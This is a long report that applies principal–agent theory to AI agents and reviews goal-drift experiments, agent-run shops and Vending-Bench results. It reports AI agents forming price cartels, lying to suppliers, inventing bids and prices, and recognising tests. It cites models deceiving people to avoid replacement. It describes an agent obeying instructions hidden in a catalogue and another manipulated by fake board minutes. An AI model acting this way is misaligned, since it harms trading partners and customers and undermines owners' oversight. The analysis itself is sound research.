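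Pay for performance can reduce the loss, but it can also distort the work. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed this in 1991 for jobs in which the employer can measure only some of the tasks. Suppose the manager of a coffee roastery gets a bonus for every tonne she sells and nothing for maintaining the machines, because nobody can tell how well she does that until they break. The bigger the bonus, the more time she shifts from maintenance to sales. The owner may do better with a smaller bonus, even though a bigger one would sell more coffee. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that the same lesson applies to AI, and that pushing a system harder on what its developers can measure may make it worse at tasks they can't.

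Contracts are also incomplete. The people who write them can't foresee every situation, and covering every situation they do foresee would cost too much. Some terms would be pointless because no court could tell whether the parties had kept them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the goals people write for AI systems are incomplete for much the same reasons.

Their example is a robot that earns a reward for every box it carries across a room. The room is empty during training, but later somebody puts a vase in the way. The robot knocks it over because breaking the vase doesn't reduce its reward. A removal worker with the same contract would walk around the vase. She knows that she might have to pay for it or lose her job or reputation, and she would feel bad about breaking it. Law, custom and conscience fill the gaps in her contract. An AI agent built on a language model would probably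 walk around the vase too, since it has learned from human writing that people don't want their vases broken. But the right answer depends on the circumstances. If the boxes contain medical equipment for injured people, the equipment matters more than the vase, unless the vase is sacred and the injured believe that breaking it would anger the gods.

### What hidden effort costs

Agency rent is what a delegate earns above the minimum needed to hire her. A small model shows where it comes from. A delegate can work hard or coast. Hard work costs her 1 and raises the chance that a project succeeds from 0.4 to 0.8. The owner sees whether the project succeeded but not how hard she worked, and can't pay her less than zero.

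If the owner could see effort, she would pay 1 for it. Because she can't, she has to offer a bonus for success. Hard work raises the delegate's chance of getting the bonus by 0.4, so a bonus of b makes hard work worthwhile for the delegate only if 0.4 × b is at least 1. The smallest bonus that works is therefore 2.5. A hard-working delegate gets it 80% of the time, so her expected pay is 2. Of that, 1 covers the cost of her effort, and the other 1 is her rent.

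The owner might decide that the bonus is too expensive. If success is worth 10 to her, she expects 8 − 2 = 6 with the bonus and 4 without it, so she pays. If success is worth only 4, she expects 3.2 − 2 = 1.2 with the bonus and 1.6 without it, so she doesn't offer it. Hard work would still have added 1.6 in value at a cost of 1, but nobody gets that gain of 0.6. Agency loss, which is everything the principal misses out on compared with having a perfectly faithful delegate, therefore differs from agency rent. The difference matters for AI because waste makes people poorer without making any AI system richer.

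Monitoring reduces the rent. If the owner can catch a coasting delegate half the time and cancel her bonus, a bonus of about 1.67 is enough, and the rent falls to a third. If the owner always catches her, the rent disappears.

### Hanson's case that the losses stay modest

Economist Robin Hanson's *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) uses the principal–agent literature to argue against Christiano's scenario, in which AI systems pursue misleading measures and some come to seek influence. Hanson expects losses from delegation to grow roughly in proportion to what delegates produce. If an owner loses 10 to rents and failures when her agent produces 100, she keeps 90, and if she loses 100 when it produces 1,000, she keeps 900. For people to end up worse off, losses would have to grow much faster than output, and Hanson knows of nothing in the literature to suggest they would.

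Economists have found many things that make delegation harder, such as hidden information, noisy results, and delegates who are hard to replace or can easily coordinate, but the delegates' intelligence isn't one of them. They usually assume that delegates are perfectly rational, and so in a sense infinitely smart, and their models still tend to produce limited rents. Hanson asks the reader to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch who needs people to run the kingdom, and suspects that the child would do better by choosing abler advisers.

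History gives this some support. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI risk, has pointed out that since the Industrial Revolution people have relied on more and more proxies and pursued them harder, while life has mostly got better.

However, Hanson's claim assumes that only intelligence changes, and other things may change too. Copies of one AI model might coordinate far more easily than human managers do, and more of their work would be hidden from their owners. In the model of hidden effort, the effect of a cleverer delegate depends on what she is clever at. Suppose a more able delegate succeeds 95% of the time when she works hard and 40% when she coasts. The necessary bonus falls to about 1.8 and her rent to about 0.7, so the owner gains from both more frequent success and a lower rent. Suppose instead that the delegate is clever at faking. Hard work still succeeds 80% of the time, but a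 project on which she coasted looks like a success 60% of the time. The bonus then has to rise to 5 and the rent to 3. If she can fake success 70% of the time, the bonus is 10 and the rent 7. At 80%, no bonus will make her work.

Critics also doubted that perfectly rational delegates in economic models tell us much about very clever ones. The delegate above is perfectly rational, but she can only work or coast, so she can't think of something that never occurred to the owner. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the literature in 2020, consulted several contract theorists, and found only two models in which the principal reasons less well than the delegate. They also warned that results in this field change a great deal when the assumptions change slightly.

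Hanson considers these generic excuses, because no theory covers every combination of assumptions. He adds that many real principals already don't know what their delegates might do, and that if such ignorance led to large-scale disasters, economists would have had good reason to study it. He therefore puts the burden of proof on those who say that AI is radically different from the cases studied in some 234,000 papers.

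Hanson is right that simplified assumptions are no reason to ignore a theory. But if economists have hardly ever modelled a principal who is much less capable than her agent, the lack of alarming results about such principals is weak evidence that they are safe.

### Ordinary rents that add up

Carlier and Davidson asked Christiano whether the scenario requires enormous agency rents, and he said that it doesn't. AI systems would earn ordinary rents, which would add up until the systems had more influence over the future than people did. The worst losses would come later and outside the delegated work. Carlier and Davidson compare this to an employee who spends her earnings on a gun and shoots her employer. In agency theory, the rents include her earnings but not the harm from the shooting.

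A permanent leak of 1% a year from people's wealth to AI systems, like the 1% loss per round in Millidge's argument, would halve that wealth in 69 years, and a 5% leak would halve it in 14. If all wealth also grows by 3% a year, a 1% leak leaves people with half of all wealth after 69 years, so they have less influence, but they own nearly four times as much as they did at the start. A 5% leak exceeds the growth, so after 14 years people have about a quarter less than when they began.

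A leak of 1% of wealth a year is larger than it sounds, because delegates usually skim income rather than wealth. If assets earn 5% a year, agents would have to keep a fifth of the return to take 1% of the wealth. If they kept a twentieth of the return, people would need about 277 years to lose half. But if AI raised returns to 20% a year, a twentieth of the return would be 1% of wealth, and people would lose wealth to their agents four times as fast.

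The leaked wealth also has to stay with the AI systems. If a government taxed the wealth they control at 2% a year and paid the proceeds to people, a 1% leak would reduce people's share to two thirds, where it would stop falling. The systems also have to be able to keep what they take. An AI agent that its owner switches off after each task can't save anything unless it passes the money or computing power to something that lasts longer than it does.

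The cryptographer Wei Dai questioned whether there would be any rents to accumulate, because competition between agents should bid them away, much as Davidson expects it to hold down AI wages. After this objection, Carlier and Davidson softened their claim that AI agents will inevitably extract some rents, saying instead that the agents could.

In the model of hidden effort, competing on pay alone doesn't remove the rent. A rival who offers to work for a bonus of 2 instead of 2.5 would gain only 0.8 from working hard, less than the 1 needed to make up for the effort, so the owner should expect her not to work hard. Competition does remove the rent if candidates can pay 1 in advance for the job. An AI agent has no money for this, but the company that sells it could make the payment. Owners can also give the same task to agents from several developers and compare the results, which is usually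 too expensive to do with managers. And if AI agents don't mind working hard, they don't need a bonus for it. Such an agent earns a rent only if it wants something else, such as computing power, and can take it without the owner seeing.

### What keeps managers in line

The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong answered Hanson's example of a child monarch with two historical cases in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*. Edward V of England lost his throne, and probably his life, to his Lord Protector, who became Richard III. Athitayawong became king of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, at ten, and his chief administrator deposed him after 36 days. One reader objected that these cases prove little unless advisers depose child rulers more often than adult ones. The objection is fair, but it doesn't undermine Armstrong's main point, which is that economists mostly study delegation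 where courts and rivals punish anyone who goes too far. Hanson's argument therefore depends on institutions still being able to catch and punish powerful AI agents.

Carlier and Davidson replied that people would soon stop using AI agents that they couldn't hold to a contract. People might, if they noticed the problem in time and could still manage without the agents. Another reply was that people usually give software goals rather than sign contracts with it, and that an AI system that really has the goal its owner intended doesn't need a court to enforce it. That is correct, but it assumes that training gave the system that goal.

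Managers face at least six kinds of pressure to behave, and some of these would carry over to AI agents better than others:

- Dismissal. An owner can replace an AI agent within minutes and owes it no severance pay. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026) studies contracts that can end as soon as the customer has seen enough poor performance. This removes bad agents, but it may not deter them, since the threat works on a manager because she needs the salary. And if a few models do most of the world's work, the replacement may have the same fault as the agent it replaces.
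- Takeover. When managers waste money, the share price falls, and somebody can buy the company cheaply and replace them. The same could happen to a company run by AI agents, as long as outsiders can see that it ought to earn more. If agents everywhere waste the same share of profits, no company looks like a bargain.
- Bankruptcy. A company that loses money for long enough closes, whoever runs it. But agents that quietly keep a twentieth of a healthy profit will never bankrupt anybody, and neither will agents that make money by harming customers.
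- Law. A court can fine a manager or send her to prison. It can do neither to an AI agent that owns nothing, so the penalty has to fall on someone else.
- Reputation. A manager who wants another job has to think about her record. An AI agent's record could be much more complete than any CV, provided that the agent can't erase or falsify it.
- Conscience. Many managers wouldn't steal even if they were sure of getting away with it.

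Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, discuss two ways to assign legal responsibility for what AI agents do. A government could require every agent that makes contracts to have a registered person or company behind it, liable for everything the agent does. But the law rarely holds people liable for what they could neither foresee nor prevent, and someone who tells an agent to "go and make a million dollars" can't foresee much of what it will do. The alternative is to treat AI agents as legal persons, as the law already treats companies, and require them to hold assets that a court can seize. This would give agents something to lose, but owning property would also make it much easier for them to accumulate wealth in their own name.

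Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that outside penalties will be hard to transfer to AI but that conscience may transfer better. People learn to feel shame even at the thought of what others would say. Developers could try to build something similar by making an AI system count an action as a loss whenever it predicts that people would judge the action wrong. The system would have to work out for itself what people around it would object to, because Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider writing down a community's values as impossible as writing a complete contract. An owner would still need a way to tell an agent with a conscience from one that behaves well only while it expects somebody to check.

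Ordinary incentives may have little effect on AI agents. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) reports 240 test runs in which mentioning incentives in an agent's instructions had no detectable effect on how often it succeeded. Giving the agent more resources raised success on the hardest kind of task from 60% to 100%, at nearly five times the cost. But extra resources make an agent more capable, and the experiment doesn't show that it would try harder to earn them.

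### Losses along a chain

Large companies depend on a chain of delegation. In a coffee company, for example, customers rely on the shareholders' desire for profit to get them good coffee, the shareholders rely on a board, and the board may soon rely on an AI system to run the business. If each link delivers 90% of what the one before it wanted, customers get 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, of what they wanted. An AI system that did exactly what the board wanted would raise this only to 81%, because the other two links would still deliver 90% each.

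The AI system might divide the work among other agents. Darapaneni and colleagues calculate that if every step loses 3% of what the principal intended, a chain of five agents loses about 14% and a chain of ten about 26%. Adding ten such steps to the end of the coffee company's chain would leave customers with about 54% of what they wanted. All these percentages are illustrative, since nobody has measured how much a real chain loses.

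Multiplying the losses is also valid only if every link makes things worse for the customer. An AI system that disobeys a dishonest board by refusing to mislead customers leaves them better off. Links can also correct earlier mistakes. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by the economist Zhong in which everyone in a chain sometimes corrects an error and sometimes adds one. The best person or system to put last is the one that corrects the most errors for each new one it adds. At present that is probably a person, but this could change.

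A chain of delegation does the most harm when nobody in it stops to ask questions. Management researchers call the range of orders that an employee carries out without thinking the "zone of indifference". Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, worry that this zone is very wide in today's AI systems, which mostly comply with any request that doesn't trigger a safety rule. A small misunderstanding at the top can then pass down the whole chain, so they want agents to recognise when an order is permitted but doubtful and go back to ask. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend giving each agent no more authority than the one above it had. They also recommend having at least one agent check the work against an independent source, because an agent that only compares its instructions with those of the agent above it can't discover that both are wrong.

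### Whose interests an AI agent has

Managers cost a firm's owners money because they have interests of their own, such as a quiet life or a bigger office. It's less clear what interests an AI agent has, and recent papers that apply agency theory to AI disagree.

Darapaneni and colleagues assume that an AI agent has no interests of its own. They still expect losses, because people can't write down everything they want, agents read things their owners never see, and owners see the results but not the reasoning. In their invented example, a manufacturer lets an AI agent reorder supplies up to a fixed value. One seller hides an instruction in its online catalogue to treat a rival's offers as unavailable. The agent obeys and overpays by 20% on forty orders before the monthly review. Only limits and checks would have helped, because the agent gained nothing by overpaying and a bonus would not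 have changed what it did.

How much checking is worthwhile depends on how errors spread. If a share a of an agent's actions goes unreviewed, Darapaneni and colleagues put the cost per action at

c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

where c is the cost of reviewing an action, h is the expected harm from an unreviewed one, and β measures how far unreviewed errors feed into later actions. With β at 1.5 and the harm at 30% of the cost of a review, the owner should leave 78% of actions unreviewed. If the harm rises to 80% of that cost, she should leave only 8% unreviewed, even though each review still costs more than the harm from a single action. The reason is that one bad action leads to others.

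Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) take the possibility of hidden goals more seriously. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* cites experiments in which AI models deceived people to avoid being replaced, and sorts such behaviour into two categories that economists have long used. Hidden action is when an agent already works against its principal in secret, like an employee who shirks. Hidden type is when an agent behaves well until it has gained trust, like a used car whose seller knows about the faults. More monitoring helps with hidden action, while hidden type calls for better tests before anyone gives the agent control.

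Economic remedies usually depend on knowing what the delegate wants. An employer can design a bonus because she knows that employees like money and dislike effort. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, ask what a designer can achieve without knowing the agent's preferences. Hadfield and Koh report conflicting evidence on whether language models have stable preferences. They also say that developers may be able to build agents that never shirk, which no employer could do with people, but that agents may find ways to cheat that no person can detect. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) adds that an AI agent can change after its owner has given it the task. A reward that worked at first might then stop working.

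In many contracts for AI services, the delegate with its own interests is the company that sells the agent. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, point out that a seller who charges by the token, the unit of text that a model reads or writes, has a reason to make its agent long-winded or to secretly use a cheaper model. They suggest paying the seller a share of the value of the result instead. In their basic model, the best share for the customer to offer is the square root of the smallest share for which the seller would do any work. If the seller needs at least 4%, the customer does best by offering 20%. She then keeps 64% of what the model's best possible work would be worth. The seller makes a profit of about 10% of that value, and roughly another 10% is lost because the seller uses less computing power than would be worthwhile.

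These losses are substantial, but the rent goes to the seller's shareholders, who are people. It could make a few AI companies very rich without giving any AI system money. According to *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026), the problem disappears when the customer can cheaply inspect which model the seller used. Heavy penalties are a less dependable remedy. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that such penalties can deter an AI system from misbehaving but can also weaken the auditor's incentive to check, since an auditor who expects to find nothing saves the cost of searching.

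The most complete model of a whole economy comes from the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) assumes that AI agents value both their firm's profit and a score that is worthless to the owner, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it. Each agent divides its computing capacity between useful work and raising the score. It shifts capacity to the score until an extra unit of capacity would be worth as much to it in useful work.

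In this model, market prices restrain the agents. When they divert capacity, firms have less useful AI and need fewer workers to go with it, so wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI more profitable, and because the agents care about profit, they divert less than they otherwise would. Workers bear part of the burden through lower wages. Prices restrain the agents less if diversion also makes a general disaster more likely, because a disaster would destroy profits but not scores. Useful work then becomes less attractive to the agents, so they divert more and raise the risk further. The same economy can settle into a state with little diversion or one with a lot. If all firms check their agents more, wages rise, useful AI becomes less profitable, and the agents regain part of their reason to divert capacity.

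To estimate the size of the problem, Pinter asked AI models from four companies for plausible numbers. Their central estimates imply that agents divert between 1.0% and 6.6% of capacity, and that the danger of a disaster adds almost nothing to this. Some of their scenarios were far worse, including two in which the chance of a disaster was about 68% and 83%. All of these figures are AI models' guesses about AI models, and nobody has measured the real ones.

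Pinter's result also depends on the agents caring about profit. An agent that cared only about its score would divert everything, whatever happened to wages. The model doesn't test Christiano's claim, because its agents use up the capacity they divert. They waste people's wealth without accumulating any themselves.

### Where the analogy ends

Agency theory assumes that the principal controls the money and can dismiss the delegate. In the model of hidden effort, the owner withholds the bonus of 2.5 until she knows whether the project succeeded. A delegate who controlled the bank account could pay herself the bonus either way, so the contract would give her no reason to work. If AI agents handle a company's payments, accounts and audit, its legal owner may likewise lack the control over money that the contract depends on.

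Being able to say no also protects the principal. If she could earn 3 by doing the work herself, she won't accept a delegate who leaves her with less than 3, however clever the delegate is. Once she can no longer take the work back, the minimum she will accept falls, and delegation that began as a good bargain could become a bad one that she can't refuse. Models that hold the principal's alternatives fixed leave this out.

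The theory also says nothing about people who aren't principals, such as a family with no shares, no savings and no wages.

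## Whether AI agents keep to the goals they are given

In 2023, Steve Phelps and Rebecca Ranson found that AI agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principal's goals in a simple online shopping task. Models at that time could hardly carry out a long task, so the result is now mostly of historical interest. Researchers have since run agents through years of simulated trading and put them in charge of real shops.

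### A simulated investment firm

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put AI agents in charge of the share portfolio of an invented firm, Apex Capital. Through its system prompt, they instructed each agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. At each step, representing a quarter of a year, the agent received new share prices and could buy and sell. The researchers sorted the shares into two groups, one for each goal, so they could tell which goal an agent was following from its trades without having to trust its own account.

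The researchers then pressured the agent with news articles about competitors succeeding with the opposite strategy, and with emails from stakeholders and employees who complained about the firm's direction. Nobody told the agent outright to change its goal. They measured drift by comparing its purchases under pressure with those it made without pressure. If an agent put 80% of its budget into the right shares without pressure and 60% with it, its drift score was 0.2.

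All four models in the experiment, all from 2024, drifted when the system prompt simply stated the goal. Over 30 quarters, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. A stronger prompt, which told the agent that the stated goal was its "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other, removed most of the drift.

Some of the drift under the weaker prompt may have been reasonable. A human fund manager whose stakeholders kept writing to demand cleaner investments would probably take them seriously, since a fund is supposed to serve its stakeholders. Arike and colleagues noticed that pressure worked best when it appealed to the models' training to be helpful, honest and harmless, as when an email explained how higher profits would help pension funds. So the scores partly measure how an agent decides whom it works for when its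 instructions are unclear.

A second experiment tested for a more worrying kind of drift, in which agents start to treat a means as an end. The agent's real goal was to cut emissions, but it first had to make profits until the firm's assets passed a set amount, and then switch. The longer the profit phase lasted, the more the agents drifted afterwards. GPT-4o mini did worst and drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best. It still switched correctly after 64 quarters, when its record exceeded 90,000 tokens, and it never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs. Agents that failed usually did so by not selling the shares left over from the profit phase, and less often by buying new shares of the wrong kind.

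To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the record of the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Drift mostly disappeared, so the record's length wasn't the cause. When they instead kept the incoming messages and replaced the agent's past replies with random text, agents drifted more the longer this altered record was. The agents seem to copy whatever they appear to have been doing so far. But most of the correlations supporting this explanation weren't statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

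If the explanation is right, this drift is more like habit than ambition. It could still matter, because a company's agents spend most of their time making money, whatever the company's purpose. A charity's trading arm, for example, might keep accumulating money after it was supposed to start spending it.

### Taking over another agent's work

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a more explicit prompt. The newer models, each run ten times with profit as the goal, showed practically no drift over 30 quarters of pressure.

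Each model then took over from GPT-4o mini, which had drifted over 30 quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction and generally made the drift worse. Models that write out their reasoning before they act did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the right goal. In a harder version, the models took over after GPT-4o mini had spent 32 quarters on a temporary goal and worked for another ten after it should have switched. Only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten quarters. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but didn't sell what GPT-4o mini had bought.

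Firms that use agents will hand over work like this all the time. Developers release new models every few months, long projects become too big for one agent to keep track of, and a firm can save money by letting a cheap model do routine work and pass the difficult parts to an expensive one. The new agent learns what the job is partly by reading what the old one did. In the coffee company, a cheap purchasing agent might gradually have come to favour the suppliers who send the most emails. Its successor may be a much better model, but it finds thirty weeks of such orders in the record and treats them as company policy, so the problem continues even though the owner thinks she fixed it by replacing the agent.

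The damage from faults passed from one agent to the next depends on how often successors correct them. Suppose each handover has a 2% chance of introducing a fault. If successors never correct faults, the chance that the firm's work is faulty after 50 handovers is about 64%. If each successor has a 50% chance of correcting an inherited fault, that figure is only around 4%. Experiments with ten runs per model are too small to reliably detect such rare faults, because an agent that drifts in 2% of runs has about an 82% chance of showing no drift in ten.

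A firm could give the new agent its instructions and the current accounts but not the old agent's messages, though this would lose some useful experience. In the experiments, those messages appeared in the new agent's own history, as if it had written them. A record clearly labelled as somebody else's might influence it less.

Changing an agent's instructions doesn't always work either. In another test, agents pursued profit for 15 quarters before the researchers rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, but Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently carried on as before. The researchers deliberately sent no message about the change, so an owner who did send one might have more success.

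Menon and colleagues also built a simulated emergency room in which models were given the goal of treating insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Messages pressed the models to abandon this goal, as did the deaths of critically ill patients, who had a 20% chance of dying at each step. Most of the newer models kept to the goal under this pressure and recovered well after taking over from GPT-4o mini. A perfect score meant leaving very sick people to wait if they had no insurance. A hospital that wanted this would suffer no agency loss, even though an agent that drifted from the goal might have saved lives.

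Some agents resist instructions that conflict with their training. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) describes programming agents whose instructions ranked one value above another, such as efficiency above security. The agents did not always keep to these instructions, depending on the model's existing values, outside pressure, and how much work had accumulated. So training may give an agent something like the conscience that keeps some managers honest. Whether an owner likes the result depends on how far she shares the developer's values.

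### A shop in an office

Running even a tiny shop is more complex than trading shares in a simulation. The AI safety company Andon Labs first tested agents at this kind of work in early 2025 with Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to close the business. When the simulation kept charging its daily fee of $2, the agent reported the charges to the FBI as a cybercrime.

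Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a real version that the company ran with Andon Labs in its San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and a tablet for payment. An agent called Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, had instructions to make profits by stocking popular products. It chose the products, set the prices and chatted with customers, who were Anthropic employees. People from Andon Labs restocked the fridge.

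Claudius lost money, mostly through incompetence. Someone offered it $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and it only promised to keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. When tungsten cubes became popular with the staff, it quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost and sold them at a loss.

Claudius also gave discounts to people who argued for them. When an employee questioned the point of a staff discount when 99% of the customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspects that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. There is no sign that Claudius had given up on making a profit. The money the shop lost on discounts went to its customers, and the agent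 gained nothing.

An episode that is harder to classify began on 31 March, when Claudius made up a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. When a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it announced that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that it had no body, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Its notes then recorded an invented meeting at which the security team had explained everything as an April Fool's joke, and it went back to normal. Anthropic doesn't know what caused this or why it stopped.

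Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the second phase, in which the researchers switched to newer Claude models and rebuilt much of the shop around them. They gave Claudius a customer database, showed it what it had paid for each item, and let it collect payment before ordering. One of the most effective changes was making it research prices and delivery times before answering a request. Claudius opened branches in New York and London, and weeks with losses largely disappeared.

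An AI manager helped much less. A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive. It set sales targets, and financial decisions needed its approval. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. This is a small real example of the problem that Catalini and colleagues assume in AI systems that check other AI systems. The two agents also sometimes chatted all night, and their messages moved from sales to "eternal transcendence", a harmless case of goal drift that firmer instructions stopped.

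Employees still had to step in when the agents made bad decisions. Claudius and Cash were about to agree to buy onions at a price fixed months in advance when somebody told them that a 1958 American law forbids such contracts. Claudius tried to hire a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It also believed an employee's unsupported claim about a vote and announced that a colleague named Mihir was now the chief executive.

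According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), *Wall Street Journal* reporters manipulated the agent running a vending machine in their newsroom into giving away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt. The newspaper reported that one of them used fake board minutes to suspend the AI chief executive's authority. Even an agent with exactly the right goal would be vulnerable to this if it couldn't tell the people it works for from impostors.

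### A store and a café

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a store in San Francisco, Andon Market. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that an agent named Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. According to Fortune (2026), Andon Labs organises such businesses with a lead agent as chief executive and other agents handling purchasing, logistics and customer messages, while people do the physical work under protections that Andon Labs has built in.

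Luna, an AI agent that ran a store, advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. It also made mistakes in their schedules and ordered far too much stock, including the candles described in Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). An AI-generated entry in an incident database, OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), adds that Luna lied about what it had done in the store, watched its employees, and tried to hire somebody in Afghanistan because of a system error. The false statements could have been deception or the result of a faulty memory, and the entry is too short to show which.

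In August the store dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote and somebody had to remind it. According to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026), Luna had issued repeated warnings and then recommended the dismissal, which people reviewed and carried out. In September, Slashdot passed on a local report that the store had no customers and was losing money fast.

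Andon Labs' café in Stockholm has also struggled. Its agent, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini and started with $21,000 and instructions to run a profitable café, be friendly, and work out the details itself. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona arranged electricity, internet, suppliers and a permit for outdoor seating. But within about a month it had spent more than $16,000 and sold only $5,700 worth of food and drink. It had ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and on some days it ordered bread so late that the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that it also ordered 120 eggs, though the café had no stove. The staff displayed the strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

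Andon Labs suspects that Mona repeats orders because the earlier ones have dropped out of its context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once. The café was still unprofitable in November. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that it had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days the café spent at least as much on Mona's tokens as it took in from customers.

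Agents that choose their own line of business haven't obviously done better. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI systems think up real businesses, such as same-day printing of funeral programmes, and compete to make the most profit. The first eight businesses listed on its page had made 11 sales and lost $1,142 between them.

Nearly all of these failures look like incompetence, often caused by poor memory, and the people around the agents deal with the consequences. Baristas change the menu, reviewers check dismissals, and Andon Labs covers the losses. No one is likely to hand over an economy to agents that can't keep a café supplied with bread, and a normal business with these results would soon go bankrupt. But bankruptcy wouldn't stop agents that make a lot of money in the wrong way.

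### When the only goal is money

In simulations, agents have become much better at running a business. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* has an agent run a vending machine for one simulated year and scores it only on its final bank balance. The agent starts with $500 and has to deal with daily fees, disruptions and suppliers who may try to cheat it, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Futurism reported an average of just over $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6, and by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had reached about $15,500. Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy could earn roughly $63,000, about four times as much.

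Many of these agents cheated. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.6 and two later Claude models had formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds, and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Opus 4.8 behaved much better. Its only remaining fault of this kind was occasional price-fixing, which researchers have also seen in much simpler pricing algorithms. But according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, the next model, Claude Fable 5, lied to a supplier about a competing offer and planned to make a rival depend on it for goods. In another of the company's simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

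TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* and Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describe four newer models. The balances are averages for agents that worked alone, but some of the misconduct occurred when several agents competed at the same location.

| Model | Average final balance | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Kept goods it had not paid for |
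| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rivals, ignored customers' complaints |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Hid duplicate shipments from suppliers as a written policy |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Invented past prices and misled suppliers about agreed terms |

This is an example of a bad proxy, as in the first part of Christiano's scenario, and is close to the opposite of goal drift. The agents were supposed to make as much money as they could, and they did so at the expense of suppliers, rivals and customers. Their owner would have no reason to object to this unless someone sued.

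It isn't clear that the cheating raises profits. Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less. If it earned less because it behaved better, competition would favour firms whose agents cheat, even if no owner wanted that. But Opus 4.8 also wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7 at the highest effort setting, so it had to condense its memory more than twice as often, which may explain its lower earnings. The September results don't settle the matter. All three new models deceived suppliers and none colluded with rivals, but their earnings differed by more than $5,000. To find out whether dishonesty raises profits, researchers would have to compare honest and dishonest versions of the same model.

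Some models also recognise that they are being tested. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench 2 and recalled from a paper about it how the simulation calculates sales. When a supplier went out of business, the agent suspected a trap, and it took customers' complaints for exam questions. It placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts, and it came 12th. Such suspicion also makes other models' conduct harder to interpret. If an agent believes that its suppliers are invented, lying to them is more like bluffing at cards than like fraud. An agent may also behave well because it expects an examiner to read the record.

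### Agents that compete for customers

Dishonest sellers would do less harm if customers had capable agents of their own. Microsoft researchers studied this in 2025 with Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which some AI agents buy for customers and others sell for businesses. The strongest models got close to the best possible results for customers, but only when the search tool showed them the right businesses. They did much worse as the market grew. All the models strongly tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a quick reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as a better product. Some buying agents also fell for manipulation, such as instructions hidden in a seller's messages.

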